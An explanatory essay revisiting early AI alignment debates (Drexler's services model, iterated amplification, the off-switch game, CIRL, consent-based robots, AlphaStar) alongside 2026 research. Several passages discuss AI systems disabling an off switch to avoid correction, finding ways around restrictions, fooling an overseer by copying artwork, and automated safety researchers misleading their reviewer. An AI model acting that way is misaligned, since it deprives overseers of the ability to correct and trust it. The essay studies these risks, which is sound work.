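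He then described how someone might build the agent. They could connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give both access to the internet. If they asked for a cure for cancer, the plan might involve deceiving people or even human extinction, although the planner's task was bounded and ended when it delivered the plan. Shah admitted that he had been wrong to think the planner's limits ruled this out. The dangerous subgoals would be in the plan and not in the planner, which he felt was easier to deal with because people can read a plan before anyone acts on it. But he could not really say why, and Dai was imagining a builder in such a hurry that the plans went straight to another machine.

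Shah eventually agreed that this was an important crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. Peter McCluskey, another commenter, thought Drexler wanted to limit powerful planning services to senior decision makers. That would work only if fairly responsible organisations had these services well before anyone else. McCluskey found this plausible but considered it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

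Dai also worried about the order in which services would arrive. A service that forecasts how disruptive a new technology will be has few past cases to learn from and may need general reasoning. A service that helps to invent the technology may need only narrow skill, so it could well come first. Shah agreed that important safety services might come late, and that it would be hard to restrict the simpler services in the meantime.

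### Language models and the agents of 2026

OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and thought its abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single model could now do many different jobs. He argued that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can adapt a general model to a narrow role with extra training or a prompt.

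His main concession was that language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his claim that AGI agents are more complex than services, because they suggested how one system could have a broad range of abilities. General agents also looked easier to build than he had thought. He was not reassured that language models lack goals of their own, because they can readily play the part of an agent that has them. These points strengthen Dai's objection, since the difficulty of building an agent was supposed to provide time to prepare.

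Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unified agent would be more valuable or safer than task-focused agents working together. Some readers argued that a person who wants an AI to earn money with almost no supervision may prefer a single agent, and that in a war an agent that keeps the whole situation in view may react faster than an organisation of services. Another reader objected that a self-modifying weapon would fail acceptance testing, because nobody could be sure that the delivered system was the one they had tested. The reply was that speed and a unified view do not require self-modification. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* says that his recent work still pushes back on agent-centred views, but that he has not said enough about when people might want agents anyway. Shah later trusted his summary of the report more than his current understanding. He had found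 the report so hard to follow that he read it three or four times for the summary, and he had not read it since.

Dai's combination of a planner, an executor and internet access is now a common design. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents built around a language model, with separate modules for memory, planning, choosing tools and checking results. Some designs split the work between planner, executor and reviewer agents. The agents can then specialise and check each other's work, but this takes more time and computation and can amplify inconsistencies when they disagree.

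The models themselves are therefore largely integrated, while the systems around them are often modular. This is consistent with Shah's forecast, since he expected modular systems to move on to harder tasks. But he and Drexler both expected a comprehensive collection of services before any general system. With language, the order was closer to the reverse, as broad models came first and developers then built services out of them.

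A single product could support either side. Suppose a company trains one general model and offers it in two forms, one with strong safeguards for the public and one with fewer restrictions for approved specialists. Ngo could point to the single general model, and Drexler could point to the different services for different customers. But the product would fit Drexler's safety case less well, because he hoped that optimisation would remove abilities a task does not need, whereas safeguards only restrict the use of abilities the model still has.

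*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes something closer to Drexler's original picture, in which coordinated specialised modules provide the breadth that people expect from AGI. It argues that this would be more attainable and sustainable than scaling up one general system. But it does not test the two approaches against each other, so it cannot settle Ngo's doubt about whether such a collection could compete.

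There is less evidence about long-term goals. In 2019 a commenter, Donald Hobson, argued that a capable system would easily find ways around its restrictions. Shah replied that it would need practice to do this well, and that training would discourage the first clumsy attempts because they would not help with the task. Hobson answered that a system that could not carry out a new plan on its first attempt would not be very intelligent. General models weaken Shah's reply, because they can apply what they learned on one task to another. The automated safety researchers that tried to mislead their reviewer did so to get a better result on their current task, so their behaviour is not evidence of a long-term goal.

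## The other research covered: amplification, learning from feedback and AlphaStar

Shah was unsure how Drexler's model should change research, partly because much of the existing work seemed useful whether or not the model was right. Developers have to specify what a bounded service should do, just as they would for an AGI agent. Much of the other technical work in the four January issues concerned this problem. The main exception was AlphaStar, whose goal was easy to specify because StarCraft has a winner.

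### Iterated amplification

A machine learning system needs a training signal, meaning some way to score its attempts. People can label a photograph or judge whether a car drove well, but nobody can reliably judge a plan for a city's transit system, and it would take years to see how the plan turned out. Developers may fall back on a substitute such as user satisfaction, which a system can raise by manipulating its users. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed building up a signal from easier questions. They called the method iterated amplification, and it has four parts that run at the same time:

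1. A person takes a hard question and asks the current model a series of subquestions, then combines its answers into an answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's part of the work, so that the person does not have to do it millions of times.
3. This imitator and copies of the current model answer many more questions together.
4. The current model trains on those questions and answers until it can answer directly, without splitting anything.

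At first the model answers at random, and the person can only get simple questions right. The model learns those answers, which lets the person handle slightly harder questions, and so on. The person and the model together only have to do a little better than the model alone. The trained model may also solve the whole problem in a way nobody would have thought to split up. Ngo had doubted that separate services could write an essay like his, but with amplification, people only need to split up the task during training.

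In one experiment, the model had to find the number of steps from one point to another in a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links. A hard-coded program took the person's place. It first checked whether a link joined the two points directly. If not, it queried the model for the first point on the route and for the distance from there to the destination, then added one to that distance. To improve the choice of first point, it compared the model's suggestion with an alternative and kept whichever the model estimated was closer to the destination.

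Suppose the shortest route from A to D runs through B and C, and the model can at first report only that linked points are one step apart. When asked for the distance from A to C, the program finds that B comes first and that C is one step from B, so it answers two. The model learns to give such answers directly. It can then report that D is two steps from B, which lets the program work out that D is three steps from A.

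The program split questions 24,000 times for this task. Across five tasks of this kind, amplification performed about as well as ordinary supervised learning without ever seeing the correct answers to the full questions. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification took at worst modestly more training steps, but about twice as much computation per question. This shows that the training can be stable without an outside measure of success. But the splitting program was correct by design, and Christiano and colleagues said that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can split up real tasks. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Amodei said the idea was in its "very early stages". They had not yet tried it with a human.

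Shah called the paper his new favourite explanation of how amplification works. He added that it covers one training method, which gives an AI a more intelligent and better informed overseer, and that it leaves out a lot of Christiano's thinking.

Issue 41 covered *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post in which Christiano compared his amplification scheme with DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo Zero learns to suggest moves and predict the winner. Its suggestions and predictions guide a search of 1,600 steps, which finds better moves than the suggestions alone. The program then trains on the search results so that it learns to suggest those moves directly, which makes the next search stronger. In amplification, splitting a question takes the place of the search.

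The rules of Go determine who wins, so even a game between two bad players gives a reliable signal. Amplification relies only on the person's judgement of how to combine the answers. Christiano therefore needed an improvement step that makes a system more capable without changing what it is trying to do. He hoped that letting a well-meaning system think for longer would do this.

A commenter thought the harder problem was the training that follows, which might copy the team's answers without its good intentions. Restricting that training to methods people can trust would also make it less competitive. He guessed that there was only a 5% chance that a safe system of this kind would take at most twice as long to build as an unrestricted one, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. These estimates put rough numbers on Dai's worry that people would abandon safer designs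 because they were not competitive enough.

### What an overseer can miss

An overseer made stronger by amplification can still lack information. In a post that issue 42 summarised, Christiano assumed that the overseer is more intelligent than the system in training because it is a person with AI help. The overseer sees the system's output, but by default only the system has access to how it produced that output. For example, a system asked to draw original artwork can copy an existing picture with a few changes, and an overseer who doesn't know the picture will reward it. In *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, Shah called this the strongest argument he knew that solving alignment requires transparency, meaning ways to see how a system reaches its decisions.

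Rare failures are another difficulty, because training improves average performance. Suppose a system behaves catastrophically in one decision out of a million. A test of 100,000 random decisions has about a 90% chance of missing the fault, but over ten million decisions the system will fail about ten times. Issue 43 covered Christiano's suggestions for dealing with such failures. He concentrated on cases where a system uses its intelligence to pursue the wrong goal, and set aside those where it merely behaves oddly in a new situation.

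In adversarial training, a second system, the adversary, searches for situations in which the first would fail, and developers train the first to behave better in them. Shah objected that the search has to find every way of failing, because missing even one could lead to a catastrophe. He thought a well-informed adversary might find them all, but could not see how anyone would know that it had.

Verification would prove mathematically that a system never breaks a given rule. Shah thought the need for a rule was close to a deal-breaker, because people cannot write down exactly what they want. Christiano suggested using the judgements of an amplified overseer instead. But most verification methods rely on checking the rule quickly and as often as needed, and this overseer would be slow and use a lot of resources.

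Transparency tools might reveal a harmful plan inside the system. Christiano reasoned that a system is only intelligent on the kind of data it trained on, so developers could look for such plans on that kind of data. Shah was not confident that this would hold for general intelligence. The tools also tend to remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. Shah wanted more research on all these methods, since each would prevent some failures, but he saw no reason to expect a strong argument that a system would never fail catastrophically.

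### Where amplification stands in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using task splitting in practical tools. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a system that breaks a complex request into a tree of small decisions. The user chooses or ranks options at each point, and the system applies these preferences through the rest of the tree, so a non-expert can guide the work without understanding all of it. The system takes task splitting from amplification, but the user states preferences about small parts of the task and doesn't have to work out the answer to a hard question.

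The assumption that the 2018 experiments left untested is still uncertain. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that splitting a task can fail when the parts are badly specified or lose context, and that the question of which tasks split usefully "remains open". Related methods have similar gaps. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls the evidence for this method mainly theoretical. Scoring each step of a system's reasoning has worked in mathematics, where developers can often check the steps, but there are fewer such checks for open-ended work. The review considers it premature to rank these methods for agents in commercial use.

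### Why uncertainty favours correction

In his own posts that month, Shah argued that AI will need continuing feedback because new technologies and institutions change what people want, so no system could learn it once and for all. But a system that simply maximises its current estimate of the reward has a reason to switch the feedback off, because a changed estimate would lead it to do things that score badly by the current one.

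The incentive can reverse if the system is uncertain about the reward and accounts for this when it plans. Feedback then helps it find out what it should do. Researchers model this with the off-switch game, in which a system can act, shut itself down or let a person decide. Suppose an assistant thinks its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user, Alice, and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and shutting down is worth 0. If Alice can tell a good plan from a bad one, she will allow the good one and stop the bad one, so letting her decide has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, the highest of the three options.

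The result depends on how reliable the assistant thinks Alice is. If she makes the right choice with probability q, letting her decide is worth 8q − 4(1 − q), or 12q − 4. This is more than 4 only if q is above two-thirds. An assistant that thinks q is lower than that will go ahead without asking.

It also depends on whether the true reward is among those the assistant considers. Suppose Alice objects to a building project because of the noise, but the assistant assumes that she can care only about speed or cost. It will interpret everything she does as evidence about speed or cost, and may become 99% sure that its plan is worth 10. By its own calculation, acting is now worth 9.7. It will defer only if it thinks she is right more than 98% of the time, which makes it most likely to ignore her when she most needs to correct it.

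Shah also noted that a more capable system might disable the switch first, then keep learning and act once it was sure of the reward. Alice would be happy with the result if the true reward was among the possibilities the system considered, but otherwise she would have no way to stop it. He concluded that people want a system that accepts shutdown because they may have specified those possibilities badly, and that uncertainty about the reward is not enough to make a system accept shutdown.

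### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

This argument is set in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Under the best strategy, the human usually teaches and the robot learns, for example when the robot acts in a way that makes the human reveal a preference. In the podcast that led issue 42, Dylan Hadfield-Menell presented CIRL as a definition of rational behaviour for the pair. He accepted that it assumes fixed preferences and that real people are not ideal maximisers. Shah likewise warned against treating it as a blueprint for a safe AI.

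Much of the later work is about making the definition usable. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), Lazarski and Fernández Fisac explain that finding the best strategy in these games is generally intractable, and they identify a class of games in which the human can reveal the goal with a single move. For example, suppose a builder needs two blocks and could pick up either one first. If one of them is useful only for the tower she has in mind, picking it up first shows a robot which tower she wants, provided that the robot expects her to choose informatively. They demonstrated this with a simple block-building task. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to play nearly optimally over repeated rounds, even if they start with no common language.

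*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to assistants built on language models, which must decide when a question is worth asking the user. The possible rewards are descriptions of the user's intent in ordinary language, which allow a far wider range than a short list of features. The assistant still relies on its own model of the user. The researchers made that model differ from the simulated users in their tests, since no real assistant will have a perfect model of its user.

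*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an assistance game represents doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If people's values do not take that form, a longer list of candidate functions will not include the right one. Hadfield-Menell's concession about ideal maximisers already pointed towards this problem, and better algorithms do not remove it.

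### Norms and consent

Shah was also interested in systems that learn what not to do. Children learn early not to litter or take other people's things, and a robot that sees a clean carpet might infer that it should not cross the carpet in muddy shoes. He thought norms could be much easier to learn than values, because people already teach them successfully and researchers can check the results against many familiar examples. People would stay in charge and use AI as a tool, much as they would with Drexler's AI services.

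The disadvantage is that powerful AI would change the world quickly, and old norms might not cover what it made possible. A goal-directed system might also find the nearest harmful action that no norm forbids. Shah thought this very likely if the norms were fixed, but possibly avoidable if they changed as fast as the world did.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield took a similar view in her talk *Alignment is social* (2025). She argued that societies depend on shared judgements about acceptable behaviour, and that AI should be able to follow those judgements as they change. A fixed document such as a constitution is not enough for this. According to the abstract for the talk at ICML, a machine learning conference, she proposed training AI to justify its behaviour in debate and using juries to decide difficult cases. These research directions leave open how a society would agree on new norms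 fast enough.

Issue 41 opened with Demski's proposal for a robot that acts only with a person's informed consent. It could not ask about every movement, so it would have to infer consent and check whenever it was even slightly unsure. Consent would need to cover the consequences the robot foresees. If someone agrees to have it buy bananas and the trip somehow causes a hurricane, the robot has respected her consent as long as it did not know that would happen. The rule could prevent the robot from helping in ways people do not understand, just as a dog cannot consent to a visit to the vet.

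Shah liked the idea as a practical design, since consent seems simpler to learn than all of human values. But he took it to be a restriction on a system with its own aims. If those aims were bad, the system would look for a harmful action that the restriction allowed. Demski replied that he had not imagined any separate aims. The robot would pick at random from the actions the user both expects and wants. Asked to get groceries, it would infer what kind of behaviour the user had in mind and follow that, without searching for the most effective way to fill the fridge.

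Shah accepted the correction. He and Demski both saw that such a robot might be unable to help with anything its user did not know how to do, such as filing a tax return. Shah suggested combining the approach with amplification, so that the overseer giving consent would know more than the robot, but he wondered what the user's expectations would then add. Demski could not rule out that a powerful learning system would develop an inner optimiser anyway, and described the whole post as speculation.

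### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player manages an economy and an army and sees only part of the map. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the company's program beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5-0 each. The program first learned by imitating human games, which alone was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. DeepMind then had a league of agents play each other for 14 days, and some got up to 200 years' worth of practice. It gave the agents different aims, such as beating a particular rival or building more of one kind of unit, so that they would not all converge on one style.

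The league was necessary because StarCraft resembles rock-paper-scissors. A program that trains only against itself may move from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without improving. DeepMind kept old versions in the league so that new ones still had to beat them. It assembled its final player from the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

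Shah pointed out that a mixture like this is safe but not always the best choice. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each move a third of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, it averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, while playing paper every time would score 1. But a player who always chooses paper will lose every game to someone who always chooses scissors, so exploiting a weak opponent requires knowing how that opponent plays. Shah thought knowing how the other player behaves mattered even more in cooperation. A wrong assumption about a partner can ruin the result for both, whereas an opponent who plays worse than expected is easier to beat.

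He was unsure whether AlphaStar drew an agent from the mixture once per game or at every step. A reader, Nebu, explained that five agents had each played one of the five games. DeepMind says it drew agents from the equilibrium without replacement. This fits Nebu's account if the mixture contained five agents, because their probabilities would then affect only the order in which they played. After losing the first game, one of the professionals prepared a counter to the strategy he had seen, and then met a different agent. The series therefore did not test how any single agent would do against someone who had studied it.

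The match conditions also favoured the program. AlphaStar could see everything visible to its units at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map. A version that had to use the camera, trained for only seven days, lost an exhibition game to MaNa. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa, but DeepMind later clarified that its bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either human opponent's. It was limited to 50 actions every five seconds, equivalent to 600 a minute, and viewers pointed out that it could use all 50 within one second of a battle. DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions, but this is hard to establish because the program could also control its units more precisely than any human could. Shah did not much care whether AlphaStar was quite superhuman, and was more struck that it came anywhere near the best players.

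Later that year DeepMind removed most of these advantages. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of AlphaStar that had to use the camera, was limited to about 22 actions in five seconds and was trained to play all three of the game's races. It played anonymously on the official server, where it reached the top league with each race and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Each race's agent was a single neural network, whereas earlier StarCraft programs had often used hand-designed parts and were much weaker. That supports Shah's forecast about integrated systems, although Drexler had no objection to training a component end to end. AlphaStar still depended on human games for its initial training. In a simplified test, agents trained without them had a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for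 agents that made full use of them.

The new league also contained "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the main players or in the whole league. In the same kind of test, adding them raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. This is a form of adversarial training. In a second post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind suggested that AlphaStar's techniques would help make AI safer and more robust. But the official games were against anonymous opponents and did not directly measure whether someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. MaNa also said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A weakness that the exploiters miss loses AlphaStar a game, but Shah's doubts were about systems for which one missed failure could be a catastrophe.
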